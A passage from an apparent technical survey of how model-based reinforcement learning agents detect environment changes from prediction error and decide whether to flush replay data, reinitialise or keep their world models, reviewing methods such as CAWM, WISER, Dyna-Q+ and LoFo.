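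The method can revise its response to an outlier as more data arrive. For the robot in the previous section, with a hazard of 0.01, the probability that nothing has changed is 0.4% just after the stride that fell 5 cm short. If the next stride is also 5 cm short, that probability falls to about two in ten million. If the next stride is normal (0 cm short), it rises to 67%, and another normal stride raises it to 80%. Most of the remaining probability is that the world changed and then changed back. The robot can return to its old belief because it kept the long run length, with a small weight.

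CUSUM keeps a single number and gives a yes-or-no alarm. The Bayesian method gives a probability for every possible time of the last change, from which the agent can also estimate how much of its recent data is still valid. This method requires a hazard (the assumed rate of change) and a prior over what the world might look like after a change. Setting the hazard wrong did considerable harm in simulations by Liakoni and colleagues.

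The exact rule's growing need for memory and computation is also a bigger obstacle for a world model. A robot estimating an average stores only a couple of numbers for each run length, while a neural world model would need a separate copy of the network for each one, trained only on data since the supposed change.

The standard version also assumes that observations between two changes are independent and identically distributed (*Unsupervised Change Point Detection for heterogeneous sensor signals*, 2023). A walking robot's observations are neither, because each posture depends on the last one and on the robot's action. *Restarted Bayesian Online Change-point Detection for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (2023) brings the method closer to reinforcement learning. It handles observations drawn from a finite set of outcomes (a multinomial distribution) and proves near-optimal bounds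 on false alarms and detection delay. This suits environments with a modest number of discrete states better than a robot with continuous joint angles.

### Detecting change while the agent is still learning

MBCD waits for its models to settle, but if an agent keeps training, its model may never settle completely. Yang designed the detector in Changepoint-Aware World Models (CAWM) for this situation. It monitors a DreamerV3 agent's dynamics loss, which measures the gap between predicted and encoded latent codes.

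A fixed threshold on this loss fails because the loss also changes when the world doesn't. It falls as the model improves, and it can rise when a better policy takes the robot into movements the model has rarely seen. A threshold high enough to avoid false alarms early in training may miss a later fault, while one low enough for a well-trained model will cause false alarms during ordinary learning.

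CAWM therefore compares each reading with the recent past. It takes one reading every 100 frames, smooths it lightly, and standardizes it by the mean and standard deviation of a trailing window of 100 readings. The window ends five readings back, so a sudden change doesn't immediately contaminate its own baseline. The standardized value z goes into a CUSUM test:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − 0.5).

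The alarm sounds when S exceeds 8, except during the first 60 readings, which are a warm-up. Subtracting the slack of 0.5 stops small fluctuations from adding up. For normally distributed readings, z − 0.5 is the exact log-likelihood ratio for a rise of one standard deviation. If those readings were also independent, a threshold of 8 would guarantee an average of at least 3,000 readings between false alarms. Smoothed training losses are not independent, so the real average could be quite different.

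Yang doubled gravity for a simulated walker in three runs with different random seeds. The detector fired 200 to 1,000 frames (2 to 10 readings) after the change, with no false alarms before it. It then triggered CAWM's response, which discards old experience from the replay buffer. The delay is short compared with retraining, which takes tens of thousands of frames. The evidence that false alarms are rare is much weaker. All three runs started from the same trained agent, and if they followed the schedule of Yang's main comparison, each had only about 400 readings before the change. Even a detector that raised a false alarm every 3,000 readings on average would probably have raised none in that time. Yang leaves calibrating the detector to a chosen false-alarm rate for future work, and reports detector timings only for the gravity change.

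The rolling baseline also absorbs slow changes in the world. Its window lags about 55 readings behind the present on average, so a steadily climbing loss must rise by about one standard deviation every 11,000 frames for z to reach the slack of 0.5. A slower rise looks like ordinary learning, so a joint that wears out over months could degrade considerably without triggering an alarm. Yang assumes an abrupt change after training has roughly converged and leaves gradual drift to later work.

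The choice of signal matters as much as the test. Yang first tried computing surprise on newly arrived transitions, but found it too weak and noisy to trigger the alarm reliably. Domberg and Schildbach use errors on new experience, but they apply a three-standard-deviation rule to each reading separately instead of accumulating evidence. If the readings were independent and normally distributed, about one in 370 would cross the limits even if nothing had changed. For a robot that takes 20 readings per second, that is a false alarm about every 18 seconds. Their 15-step errors overlap in time, so this rate is only a rough guide. They also report that the errors of a fully trained model stay largely flat.

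Averaging observation error over all state variables can also hide a change. Domberg and Schildbach put socks on the rear wheels of a physical model car to reduce its grip. The car sometimes spun in corners and its reward fell by about 20%, but the average error barely changed. The error in angular velocity alone had a clear peak. A separate test for each variable would have detected the change more easily, but each additional test adds another chance of a false alarm.

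### A test that sets its own threshold

All these detectors have parameters that someone must choose. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues, 2023) argues that choosing a threshold requires some idea of what changes to expect, which an agent facing an unforeseen change doesn't have. It proposes a test that takes its threshold from the world model itself.

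Their agent uses DreamerV2, the predecessor of DreamerV3. At each step, they compute four versions of the latent code's distribution. The *full* version uses the agent's memory and the current image. Another uses only the memory, another only the image (with the memory blanked out), and the last uses neither. The test treats a step as normal as long as

KL(full ‖ memory only) ≤ KL(full ‖ neither) − KL(full ‖ image only).

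The left side is the surprise, meaning how much the image changes what the agent predicted from memory. The right side is how much closer the model gets to the full answer with the image alone than with no information. In a familiar world, the left side is small because memory predicts the code well, and the right side is large because the image is informative. With invented numbers, the comparison might be 1 against 20 − 4 = 16. After a change, memory predicts badly, so the left side grows. The model may also interpret the strange image poorly without memory, which shrinks the right side. The comparison could then be 15 against 18 − 9 = 9, and the test flags the step because the left side is larger. If the right side is negative, the test always flags the step, because the left side is a KL divergence and can't be negative.

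Zollicoffer and colleagues trained agents in normal versions of several simulated environments, then ran them for 300 episodes in each altered version without further training. They compared the test with Recurrent Implicit Quantile Networks (RIQN), an earlier detector that runs a separate CUSUM test on the prediction error of each observed feature. The results varied widely with the kind of change. In this sample, delay is the average number of steps from when the change was first observable to when it was detected. AUC is the probability that an altered step gets a higher anomaly score than a normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

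| Change | KL test: delay | KL test: AUC | RIQN: delay | RIQN: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway (Atari): cars become invisible | ≤ 0.01 | ≥ 0.99 | 2.9 | 0.94 |
| Walker: higher friction | 5.9 | ≥ 0.99 | 13.6 | 0.72 |
| Seaquest (Atari): altered gravity | 45.8 | 0.95 | 157.3 | 0.39 |
| Boxing (Atari): one arm | 52.6 | 0.71 | 347.5 | 0.51 |
| Cart-pole: low noise | 24.1 | 0.85 | 3.7 | ≥ 0.99 |
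| Quadruped: higher damping | 112.9 | 0.51 | 103.0 | 0.49 |

In unaltered environments, the KL test's false-positive rate was at most 1% in every environment, while RIQN's averaged 31% on the Atari games and 28% on the simulated robots. RIQN often detected changes sooner on the cart-pole, but its false-positive rate there reached 68%, so part of its speed came from raising alarms so often. CUSUM's performance depends on the error signal and on settings that must suit each environment, so RIQN's poor results don't count against CUSUM in general.

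The KL test does worst when damping changes in the joints of the four-legged robot, scoring close to chance. The agents in these experiments saw only images, and a change in damping probably alters very little from one frame to the next. This is a concern for robotics, where many real faults are of this kind. The test also uses only latent codes, so it could not detect a change in rewards that left the images the same, whereas MBCD also predicts the reward.

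Because the test has no threshold, it can't be adjusted to trade slower detection for fewer false alarms, or the reverse. A robot that could do damage by carrying on might need a quicker alarm than one that can safely wait. The test checks each step separately, so a single corrupted image could trigger it as easily as a lasting change. If the false-positive rate is per step, even a rate of 1% could mean a false alarm every hundred steps. The theoretical argument for the inequality also assumes a perfectly trained model.

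The test can also flag something that hasn't changed but that the agent has rarely seen. In one grid world, Zollicoffer and colleagues disabled the goal and checked whether the test flagged the agent's contact with it. Accuracy was only 0.49. The agent had learned to go through a door from left to right and had hardly ever seen it from the other side, so the test flagged that view as new. When the researchers trained the agent from both sides of the map, accuracy rose to 0.91.

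The policy's uncertainty did not help detect change. Zollicoffer and colleagues found only a weak relationship between the world model's surprise and the randomness of the policy's choices, so an agent can act decisively even when its model no longer predicts the world well. Domberg and Schildbach assume, by contrast, that the policy will be unsure where the world model predicts badly.

### Testing recorded data

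Changes do not always have to be detected immediately. For example, before training a policy on old records, a researcher may want to know whether they all describe the same world. *Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2022) presents a test for this. One of its motivating cases is a study that sends activity prompts to medical interns, who may respond less and less as they get used to the messages.

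One test checks for changes in the optimal Q-function instead of using prediction error. This function gives the expected discounted sum of rewards from taking a given action in a given state and acting optimally afterwards. For each candidate change time, the test estimates one Q-function from the data before that time and another from the data after it. It measures the difference between the two, gives less weight to candidates near either end of the record, and uses the largest weighted difference as its test statistic. To judge whether that value could be due to chance, it simulates the statistic 2,000 times with random noise in place of a real change. To find the most recent change, it repeats the test on windows that reach progressively further back from the present.

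In simulations with 25 or 100 subjects and 100 time points each, the test kept false positives near the intended 5%, and it detected changes more often with more subjects. Gradual changes were harder to detect than abrupt ones, especially when the window extended only slightly past the change. The test can still detect gradual changes because it compares long stretches of data and has no rolling baseline to absorb the drift.

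The test looks for changes in the optimal Q-function, which determines the best policy, so it ignores any change in the dynamics that leaves the Q-values unchanged. This is useful for choosing which records to train on, but less useful to an agent that must repair a world model, because a change in the Q-function could come from the transitions or the rewards. Li and colleagues leave separate tests of the two to future work.

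## When is prediction error a poor guide to revision?

An agent that revises its model whenever its predictions fail can revise it needlessly, because prediction errors can rise even when the dynamics haven't changed. It can also miss changes that leave its errors low. Even when it detects a real change, revising the model is wasted work if the change doesn't affect the agent's task.

### Noise that no model can predict

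The usual example is the "noisy television", which shows random static. Like the rustling leaves described earlier, it can trap an agent that earns extra reward for prediction error. A gate that uses raw error has the same weakness. A robot in a room with such a television would keep revising its model for as long as it stayed there, without improving it.

The Bayesian rule for γ avoids this problem if the agent already knows which observations are pure noise, because static is then as probable under the current belief as under the prior, and S stays near 1. A learned model, however, has to learn which of its errors are noise.

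Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, do this by measuring whether errors are getting smaller. Their method, Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), periodically updates a dynamics model that predicts the next observation. A second network, the error model, estimates how large the dynamics model's error would have been before its latest update. The reward for exploring is then

r = (expected log error before the update) − (log error now).

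The two terms are about equal in front of the television, so the reward is close to zero. The reward is positive where the model is improving. Hou and colleagues use an averaged error instead of comparing the model with one saved earlier copy, because they show that such a comparison can be negative even when the agent has learned something. With the averaged error, and under simplifying assumptions about the noise, the reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information gained about the model's parameters.

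*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) tests several such rewards in a 30-by-30 grid. Each cell in the left half shows a fixed pattern of 200 binary pixels, while cells in the right half show a new random pattern at every visit. The table gives the model's average error on the learnable left half after 35,000 steps.

| Reward for exploration | Final error on learnable cells |
|---|---|
| None (random walk) | 2.35 |
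| Raw prediction error | 7.11 |
| Improvement after one training step | 2.94 |
| Error minus a learned noise floor (Curiosity-Critic) | 1.86 |
| Error minus the true noise floor | 1.74 |

Guessing 0.5 for every pixel gives an error of 7.07, so the agent that followed raw error had learned nothing useful about the left half. Rewarding one-step improvement was worse than walking at random. Bhaskara and Wang attribute this to noise in single measurements. Another reason may be that training on a random picture makes the model slightly better at that picture, which counts as progress.

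The paper's method trains a network, the critic, to predict the error that remains after each update. For the random cells, the critic's estimate was within 5% of the true noise floor after 400 steps. The critic can learn the noise floor early because estimating how hard a pattern is to predict is easier than predicting the pattern.

LPM was also robust to noise. In a version of the mountain-car control task, one action replaced the observation with random numbers. Adding this action reduced LPM's coverage of the possible states from 76.5% to 67.0%, while the coverage of a method that measures error only in features the agent can control fell from 90.9% to 12.8%. Without the noise, though, four of the six other methods explored more than LPM.

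Subtracting a noise floor removes the first term from the earlier formula for expected squared error, σ² + σ²/n + M². The remainder still combines error from what the model has not yet learned with error from changes in the environment. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, for example, LPM's reward jumped when the agent reached an unseen region after about 20 million steps, although the game's rules had not changed.

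Learning progress would also be difficult to use in a gate, because the agent can measure it only after updating something. The agent could train a copy of its model on the new data and adopt the copy if errors fall. Even this test could miss a change such as a joint that has worked loose and now moves at random. Training would hardly improve the average prediction, but the agent should still revise the model to predict a wider range of outcomes. Neither paper tests its method in a world whose rules change.

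### Corrupted sensors

If sun glare blinds a car's camera, the agent should ignore the image and keep its model. In *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025) present WISER, a method for this that uses surprise to reject observations and never retrains the model in response. They apply it mainly to DreamerV3 and measure surprise as the KL divergence that DreamerV3 already computes between its encoded and predicted latent codes.

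When the agent has several sensors, WISER works as follows:

1. It encodes each sensor's reading alone and computes its surprise.
2. It ranks the sensors from most to least surprising.
3. Starting from the full set, it removes them one at a time in that order and recomputes the surprise.
4. The agent acts on the latent code with the lowest surprise.

For seven sensors, this search takes at most 14 evaluations, while an exhaustive search would try over a hundred combinations. The two searches gave similar driving scores in most tests. A missing sensor would itself raise an ordinary model's surprise, so Zollicoffer and colleagues train theirs with randomly chosen sensors blanked out.

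An agent with one sensor needs a different test. WISER blanks the model's memory, encodes the image, and measures the decoder's reconstruction error. If the error is more than five standard deviations from its average in the normal environment, the agent rejects the image and relies on the code predicted from memory. When an acceptable image arrives, the agent realigns its internal state with that image.

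Zollicoffer and colleagues tested the multi-sensor version of WISER in CARLA, an urban driving simulator, on stop signs, right turns and four-lane driving. They corrupted up to five sensors with random noise, glare, jitter or delay. The unmodified DreamerV3 agent's scores fell most steeply, often to near zero or below. WISER generally kept the highest scores, and they dropped little as more sensors were corrupted, although delayed images hurt every method. When the test images had added Gaussian noise, WISER roughly matched an agent trained on images with that noise.

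In Safety-Gymnasium, simulated agents must reach goals or press buttons without entering hazards. The agents had three overlapping camera views. WISER again had the most consistent scores when views were corrupted, and its score relative to safety violations was competitive with those of the other methods.

Another CARLA experiment compared other ways to decide which images to reject when the car has only one sensor. With 75% of the images corrupted, a classifier trained to recognize Gaussian noise scored 572 under that noise but −578 under glare. Rejecting images by KL surprise scored 242 under the noise and 100 under glare. These scores had a wide spread, but they suggest that surprise is less effective than a specialized detector against a fault the designer expected, but safer against an unexpected one.

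In WISER's multi-sensor experiments, at least one sensor always stayed clean. WISER also assumes that a surprising sensor is faulty, which could hide a real change from the agent. For example, if the walking robot's motor weakened, its joint sensors would correctly measure short strides and would probably be the most surprising. WISER would then tend to drop them in favour of sensors that still fit the outdated model.

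Zollicoffer and colleagues briefly tried something similar in Crafter, a survival game, where they reprogrammed some cows to attack like zombies. Dropping surprising views of the game improved the agent's scores. But WISER doesn't revise the agent's model, so the model didn't learn that cows had become dangerous.

This problem affects the single-sensor test less. The test blanks the memory, so it measures whether an image resembles the model's training images, whether or not the memory would have predicted it at that moment. A view of the robot's legs taking short steps should therefore pass. An image that the decoder can't reconstruct suggests a sensor fault. If the decoder reconstructs an image well but the memory failed to predict it, that is better evidence of a change in the dynamics.

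### New places with the same rules

Mesbah and Wu's four-room experiment isolates another cause of error. They trained two kinds of agent in one room for 100,000 steps, with six random seeds. Dyna-Q learns the values of actions from both real experience and experience simulated by its model. TD-MPC plans in a learned latent code. After training, they froze the models and tested them from every valid position and direction in each room. In all rooms, the agent could turn left, turn right, or move one cell forward if that cell was free.

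They measured the result with a log generalization gap,

G = log₁₀(E / E_train),

where E is the squared one-step prediction error in the test and E_train is its average in the training room. A gap of 0 means no degradation, and a gap of 1 means ten times the error. The ratio compares each model with its own performance in training, which is necessary because TD-MPC's errors are in latent units and Dyna-Q's are not.

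For both kinds of agent, errors rose in the unseen rooms when the models received global coordinates, and were much more stable when the models received distances to obstacles. Models that received both fell in between. The rise was largest where the coordinates lay far outside the training range. The training room was 13 cells wide on a coordinate scale of 156, so each model had seen only about a twelfth of the range of either coordinate.

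The rooms also differed in layout, so Mesbah and Wu ran a control that shifted the training room by 26 or 39 cells and left everything else, including the rules and obstacles, unchanged. Prediction errors still grew when the model used global coordinates, but stayed much lower when it used distances. Only the change in coordinates could have caused the increase.

The rule for moving forward is still true, but the network has learned it only for certain coordinate values, so revising the dynamics would be the wrong repair. Resetting the model would discard a correct rule, and a model bank would store another copy of it for every room. Training only on the new room could make predictions worse in the old one. The agent should instead train on the old and new experience together, or use a representation in which both rooms look alike.

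Learning a latent code doesn't guarantee a representation that carries over to new places. Mesbah and Wu trained a simple classifier to read the agent's direction from TD-MPC's code in the training room, and it did not always work in the other rooms. They also call their distance observations an optimistic reference, because they chose them to be insensitive to shifts in position. A real camera image mixes information that carries over with information that doesn't.

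In another control, the obstacles moved but the room stayed where it was. A model that receives only global coordinates can't detect obstacles directly, so it has to learn their positions as part of its dynamics. After the move, those dynamics are wrong and need revision. A model that receives distances can detect the moved obstacles directly, and its dynamics still hold. Whether the same event calls for revision therefore depends on what the model observes.

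### Changes where the agent does not go

An agent can only make prediction errors about things it tries. In *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* (1990), Sutton demonstrated the consequences with two mazes. His agents took ten simulated steps for each real one and earned a reward for reaching the goal.

Prediction error is a poor guide to revision when the environment improves somewhere the agent doesn't go. In Sutton's blocking maze, a short path to the goal was open for 1,000 steps, then Sutton closed it and opened a longer one. Dyna-Q ran into the new barrier, which its model had not predicted, and found the other path after about 800 steps. In the shortcut maze, only a long path was open for the first 3,000 steps, then Sutton opened a shorter one and left the long one unchanged. Dyna-Q never found the shortcut. It kept to the long path,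 where every prediction was still correct, so a gate based on prediction error would not have triggered a revision.

A robot could have the same problem after a repair. If it had learned to spare a weak leg, it might never send that leg the strong commands that would show it was working again.

Sutton's remedy, Dyna-Q+, adds an exploration bonus to the reward used in each value update:

Q(x, a) ← Q(x, a) + β[r + ε√n + γe(y) − Q(x, a)].

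Here x is the state, a the action, r the reward and y the next state. Q(x, a) is the estimated value of the action, and e(y) is the value of the best action in y. The discount on future rewards is γ, the learning rate is β, and ε sets the size of the bonus, while n is the number of time steps since the agent last tried action a in state x. Planning spreads the bonus backwards through the maze, so an agent can take a long detour to test an action it hasn't tried recently. Of the three agents Sutton compared, only Dyna-Q+ found the shortcut.

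The bonus makes sense if knowledge becomes less reliable with age. If each action's outcome has a 0.1% chance of changing per step, an outcome that the agent last checked 700 steps ago has about a 50% chance of being unchanged. The bonus also can't trap an agent in front of a television, because each look resets the count of steps since the last check to zero.

Re-exploring slightly reduced Dyna-Q+'s reward before the shortcut opened, and Sutton notes that in a world that never changes, Dyna-Q+ would eventually do worse than plain Dyna-Q. He suggests adjusting ε to how changeable the world is. *Exploration Bonuses and Dual Control* (Dayan and Sejnowski, 1996) later derived exploration bonuses from an explicit statistical model of the agent's uncertainty and tested them in mazes with movable barriers.

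Sutton's mazes were small enough for the agent to record how long ago it had tried each action in each state. A robot with continuous joint angles would have to estimate how long ago it tried something similar. It could also damage itself by retesting an action that used to make it fall.

### Drift that becomes the new normal

A gate with a rolling baseline, like CAWM's, can miss a slow change even when the agent meets it at every step.

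Suppose wear shortens a robot's strides by 0.001 cm each time, and stride length has noise with a standard deviation of 1 cm. A baseline averaged over the last 100 strides lags by about 50 strides, so a new stride differs from it by an average of 0.05 cm, or 0.05 standard deviations. A gate with a threshold of three standard deviations would trigger hardly more often than for a robot without wear. This would still be true after 10,000 strides, when the robot would fall 10 cm short each time. A CUSUM test with a fixed baseline of 0 cm, designed for a shift of 2 cm and with a threshold of 100, would trigger after about 1,300 strides, when the shortfall was 1.3 cm.

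How much harm this does depends on what the agent does between alarms. If its model trains continuously on mostly recent data, it can follow the drift without one. The danger is greatest for a system like Domberg and Schildbach's, in which the model stops training until the gate opens. But a fixed baseline is also easier to use with such a system, because the earlier objection, that a model's errors fall as it learns, doesn't apply while the model is frozen. Its errors can still rise because the robot has moved to an unfamiliar place, so the comparison is most reliable if the robot occasionally repeats the same short exercise in the same place.

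### Changes that do not matter to the task

If someone repaints the walls, a model that predicts camera images will make large errors, but a robot that only has to walk forward can carry on as before. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a precise account of which errors an agent can afford. It uses the Bellman operator, which computes the value of a state from the next reward and the value of the next state:

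T_π v(s) = E[r + γv(s′)].

Here π is a policy, v is a function that assigns a value to each state, γ is the discount, and E averages over the policy's actions and their possible outcomes. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of value functions if they give the same result for every combination of a policy and a value function from those sets. An agent that plans only with those policies and functions can use either model, even though one may be quite wrong about other details, such as the colour of the walls.

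The set of acceptable models shrinks as policies or value functions are added, until only the true model remains. In a world with 100 states and four actions, the transition function has 39,600 free parameters. Grimm and colleagues prove a bound under which requiring correct updates for all policies and 50 independent value functions can still leave 20,000 of them undetermined. They also show that ordinary maximum-likelihood training can miss a value-equivalent model even when the network can represent one.

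Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, measured how a model's prediction errors affect planning. In their grid world, an agent had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Six of the twelve state variables mattered to this task, and the other six described distractions such as a randomly moving object. The researchers varied how much noise they added to the model's predictions for each group of variables. Two models had almost the same total error (0.151 and 0.152), but the agent succeeded 97% of the time with the model that had noise added only to the distractions, and 37% of the time with the other.

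Across 55 models, success had a rank correlation of only −0.25 with total error, but −0.84 with error weighted by each variable's effect on the optimal value. The experiment's design partly guarantees this result, because the planner looked up values using only the relevant variables, so noise in the others couldn't affect it. The result still shows that total error may be a poor guide to the quality of plans.

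A gate could apply the same idea by comparing the observed r + γv(s′) with the model's prediction. Such a gate would ignore repainted walls, and the noisy television as long as the picture had no effect on the value of the state. It would avoid retraining, and thereby disturbing, a model that still serves its purpose. Grimm and colleagues use value equivalence to train models, and Wang and colleagues use relevance to evaluate them, so neither paper shows how well such a gate would work.

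The main risk is that relevance depends on the task. Wang and colleagues used a second task in which a previously irrelevant colour determined which of two goals was safe, so errors about the colour now mattered. They report that models with the same total error can rank in opposite orders on different tasks. A robot that only has to walk could ignore a broken gripper for weeks and then plan its first lifting task with a model in which the gripper still works.

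The agent must also learn which variables are relevant, and it may have learned this before the world changed. If wet floors were harmless when the robot's soles were new, its value function will give wet floors no weight, and the gate may not respond until the robot slips on its worn soles and falls. Wang and colleagues computed their weights from the exact solution of the task. They also tried estimating the weights from a learned model, but report a negative result.

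### Telling the cases apart

The size of a single error can't separate these cases, but further observations could narrow them down:

| Situation | Observation that would point to it | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible noise | Training a copy of the model doesn't reduce its error on new samples | Keep the model, unless the noise level has changed |
| Corrupted sensor | One sensor disagrees with the others, or the decoder can't reconstruct the image even with the memory blank | Ignore the reading |
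| Unfamiliar place, same rules | Errors disappear when the agent returns to familiar ground | Add new data and keep the old |
| Change where the agent doesn't go | An action it has long neglected now has a different result | Revise the model for that action |
| Slow drift | Errors on a standard exercise are higher than they were months ago | Revise the model |
| Change irrelevant to the task | Observations differ from predictions, but rewards and values don't | Postpone the revision |
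| Abrupt change relevant to the task | Errors persist on familiar ground and in several sensors, and fall when a copy trains on new data | Revise the model |

Some of these checks need only computation, but others require the agent to act to gather information. The detectors in the previous section use only the errors that the agent's ordinary behaviour produces. If a robot's errors suggest a weak motor, it could walk back to the corridor where it learned its gait and repeat a few normal strides, which would rule out unfamiliar ground as the cause. This takes time away from its task, and if the motor is failing, the robot might not reach the corridor.

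## What should be replaced after a detected change: the data, the model or neither?

After an alarm, an agent still has to decide what to do with its model and its stored experience. A robot whose detector has correctly signalled a weak motor could respond in at least five ways:

| Response | Stored experience | Dynamics model |
|---|---|---|
| Keep training | Keep all of it | Continue from the current weights |
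| Flush | Delete all but the most recent | Continue from the current weights |
| Reinitialise | Keep or delete | Start again from random weights |
| Use a model bank | Keep a separate store for each context | Switch to a stored model that fits, or add a new one |
| Forget locally | Delete old experience only in situations where new experience arrives | Continue from the current weights |

Local forgetting doesn't need an alarm, because the agent can do it with every new observation.

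### Flushing compared with reinitialising

Yang compared the first three responses on the simulated walker used to test CAWM's detector. Yang trained one DreamerV3 agent for 150,000 frames, saved it with its replay buffer, and ran copies for another 130,000 frames. After 40,000 frames of each copy's run, either gravity doubled or the motors lost half their gain. Each copy responded at the known moment of the change, so the detector's timing couldn't affect the comparison.

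The passive copy kept training on its full buffer. For the flushing copy, Yang cut the buffer's maximum size from about 150,000 transitions to 10,000. DreamerV3 deletes its oldest experience when the buffer exceeds its limit, so after roughly 10,000 frames only experience from the changed world remained. The flushing copy kept all its network weights. For the third copy, Yang reset the latent dynamics and the prediction heads to random weights, restarted the optimizer, and kept the encoder and the policy. The table gives the mean return over three random seeds.

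| Change | Frames since the change | Passive | Reinitialised dynamics | Flushed replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity doubled | 0–30,000 | 268 | 171 | 323 |
| | 30,000–90,000 | 256 | 441 | 459 |
| | All 90,000 | 260 | 351 | 414 |
| Motor gain halved | 0–30,000 | 172 | 183 | 278 |
| | 30,000–90,000 | 173 | 440 | 467 |
| | All 90,000 | 173 | 354 | 404 |

In the first 30,000 frames, flushing beat reinitialising in every seed, with a return about 150 higher under doubled gravity and 95 higher after the motor fault. The reinitialised agent's return crashed a second time just after the change, which Yang attributes to having to relearn the dynamics from scratch. Under doubled gravity, the reinitialised agent at first did worse than the agent that made no special response. Flushing and reinitialising were about equal in the later window, which Yang reports as a tie, although flushing still led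 by 56, 23 and 2 in the three seeds after the motor fault.

None of the agents returned to the walker's pre-change level of about 900. Some of this loss may have been unavoidable because the walker had only half its strength, but Yang doesn't report the return of an agent trained under the new dynamics from the start, so it is unclear how much. Yang also says the passive agent never recovered, which is a strong claim for a run of 90,000 frames. If the agent's buffer kept every transition, those from before the change still outnumbered the new ones at the end of the run.

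Yang also leaves unclear what data the reinitialised agent trained on. The paper presents reinitialising as a replacement for flushing, which suggests that this agent kept its old experience. But it also says that the two responses differ only in whether the agent discards its learned dynamics, which suggests that the old experience was flushed in both cases. If the reinitialised agent kept it, that agent reached 440 after the motor fault while training on much the same mixture that left the passive agent at 173. Stale data would then be harmful only in combination with the old weights, which would weaken the case for blaming the data.

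In a separate run, CAWM's own detector triggered the flush. Under doubled gravity, the agent beat the passive one by 203 after the first 30,000 frames, the same lead as when the timing of the change was known, so the short detection delay made little difference. Yang doesn't report this run for the motor fault.

These experiments come from one author and cover one task. All the runs use the same trained agent, so the three seeds give little evidence of how agents with other training histories would respond. Both changes were also abrupt and permanent, so the experiments don't test whether deleting old experience hurts an agent when earlier conditions return.

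### Why flushing can do harm

Yang also tried a milder change, in which gravity rose by half. The passive agent climbed back to about 900, while the flushing agent levelled off at about 716. Yang attributes the difference to much of the old experience still being valid.

The earlier formula for weighting old and new data gives a first idea of where the line between mild and severe should be. Suppose the agent estimates one number and can either pool all its data or use only the new data. Comparing the two expected errors shows that flushing gives the better estimate when

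M² > σ²/n₀ + σ²/n₁,

where M is again the size of the change, σ² the noise variance, and n₀ and n₁ the numbers of old and new observations. The right-hand side is the squared difference that noise alone would typically produce between the old average and the new one. With 150,000 old observations, 10,000 new ones and a noise variance of 1, flushing is better for any M above about 0.01. If normal gravity counts as 1, a rise to 1.5 is nearly fifty times that threshold, and flushing should have won easily.

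So the formula leaves out something important about old experience. Besides measurements of gravity, a walker's replay buffer records how the legs move together, what the start of a fall looks like and which postures earn reward. The latest 10,000 transitions may contain few examples of some of these. A simpler possible cause is the buffer's maximum size. Yang mentions no later increase in it, so the flushing agent may have kept discarding useful new experience for the rest of the run. Testing a flushed buffer that could grow again would show which explanation is right.

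Yang suggests scaling the amount of forgetting to the size of the detector's statistic. CAWM's CUSUM total isn't well suited to this, because the alarm goes off soon after the total passes 8, whatever the size of the change. The total's rate of increase is more informative but noisy. Under doubled gravity, the detector took 2 to 10 readings to raise the alarm. If the total started from zero, the standardized loss averaged at least 4.5 over the shortest delay and about 1.3 over the longest, even though the change was the same.

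### Changes in one part of the world

Doubled gravity affects every step the walker takes, so its new experience soon covers most of what it needs to relearn. Many changes are more local, such as a single blocked corridor. *The LoCA Regret* (Van Seijen et al., 2020) introduced a test for local changes, called Local Change Adaptation (LoCA). *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi et al., 2022) simplified it.

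In the simplified test, the environment has two targets, the first with a reward of 4 and the second with a reward of 2, so from most places the agent should head for the first. Then the first target's reward drops to 1 without warning. From then on, the agent is confined to a small zone around the first target while it trains. The experimenters regularly pause training and test the agent from starting points all over the environment. To pass, it must infer that it should now go to the second target from places it hasn't visited since the change, so it has to update its reward prediction for the first target and remember everything else.

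Wan and colleagues gave this test to DreamerV2 and to PlaNet, a related agent that plans at decision time. The task was to move the tip of a two-part arm onto a target, using images as input. Both agents failed with their full replay buffers because the old rewards made them overestimate the first target. They also failed when the experimenters emptied the buffer at the moment of the change. DreamerV2 then predicted the first target correctly, but its predictions for the rest of the environment were completely wrong. It had no data from the rest of the environment to train on, and neural networks tend to lose old knowledge when they train only on new data, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

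This is a serious objection to flushing the buffer as a general response to change. The experimenters cleared it at exactly the right time, so even a perfect detector wouldn't have helped.

*Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) proposes a buffer called LoFo that deletes old experience only near new experience. Before normal training, the agent acts at random and trains a network to give similar codes to states that are one action apart. When a new transition arrives, LoFo finds the stored transitions whose starting states have codes within a set distance of the new one's. It deletes the oldest of these if their number has reached a set limit, then stores the new transition. Experience from places the agent no longer visits stays in the buffer indefinitely.

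A simple agent that trains on simulated experience passed the test in two small environments when it used LoFo. In a version of the mountain-car task, its buffer ended with about 30,000 transitions, while the best ordinary buffer held 4.5 million and still failed. In a small grid world, LoFo kept about 25,600 transitions, or 100 for each of the 256 possible states. Two large ordinary buffers did almost as well for a while after the change, when they held plenty of new rewards and enough old experience from elsewhere. Their performance then declined as experience from the zone replaced the rest.

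DreamerV2 also passed the arm task with LoFo. Its predicted reward for the first target fell to about 1, the correct value. With a large ordinary buffer, the prediction was about 2.5, halfway between the old reward and the new one. With a small ordinary buffer, the prediction was correct, but the agent had forgotten the second target.

LoFo doesn't use surprise, so it can't have false alarms or missed changes. It deletes old data at the same rate whether or not the world has changed, which leaves few samples for each estimate. In the mountain-car task, LoFo kept a single transition per neighbourhood, which works when outcomes are certain but would work poorly in a noisy world. Even in the grid world, agents did better after the change when LoFo kept more transitions per state.

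Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues tested only changes in reward, and they point out that a change in dynamics could also alter which states are close together. DreamerV2 trains on sequences, so its version of LoFo keeps the old sequences and blanks out only their outdated rewards. If a motor weakened, DreamerV2 would therefore continue to train its latent dynamics on the strong motor's behavior.

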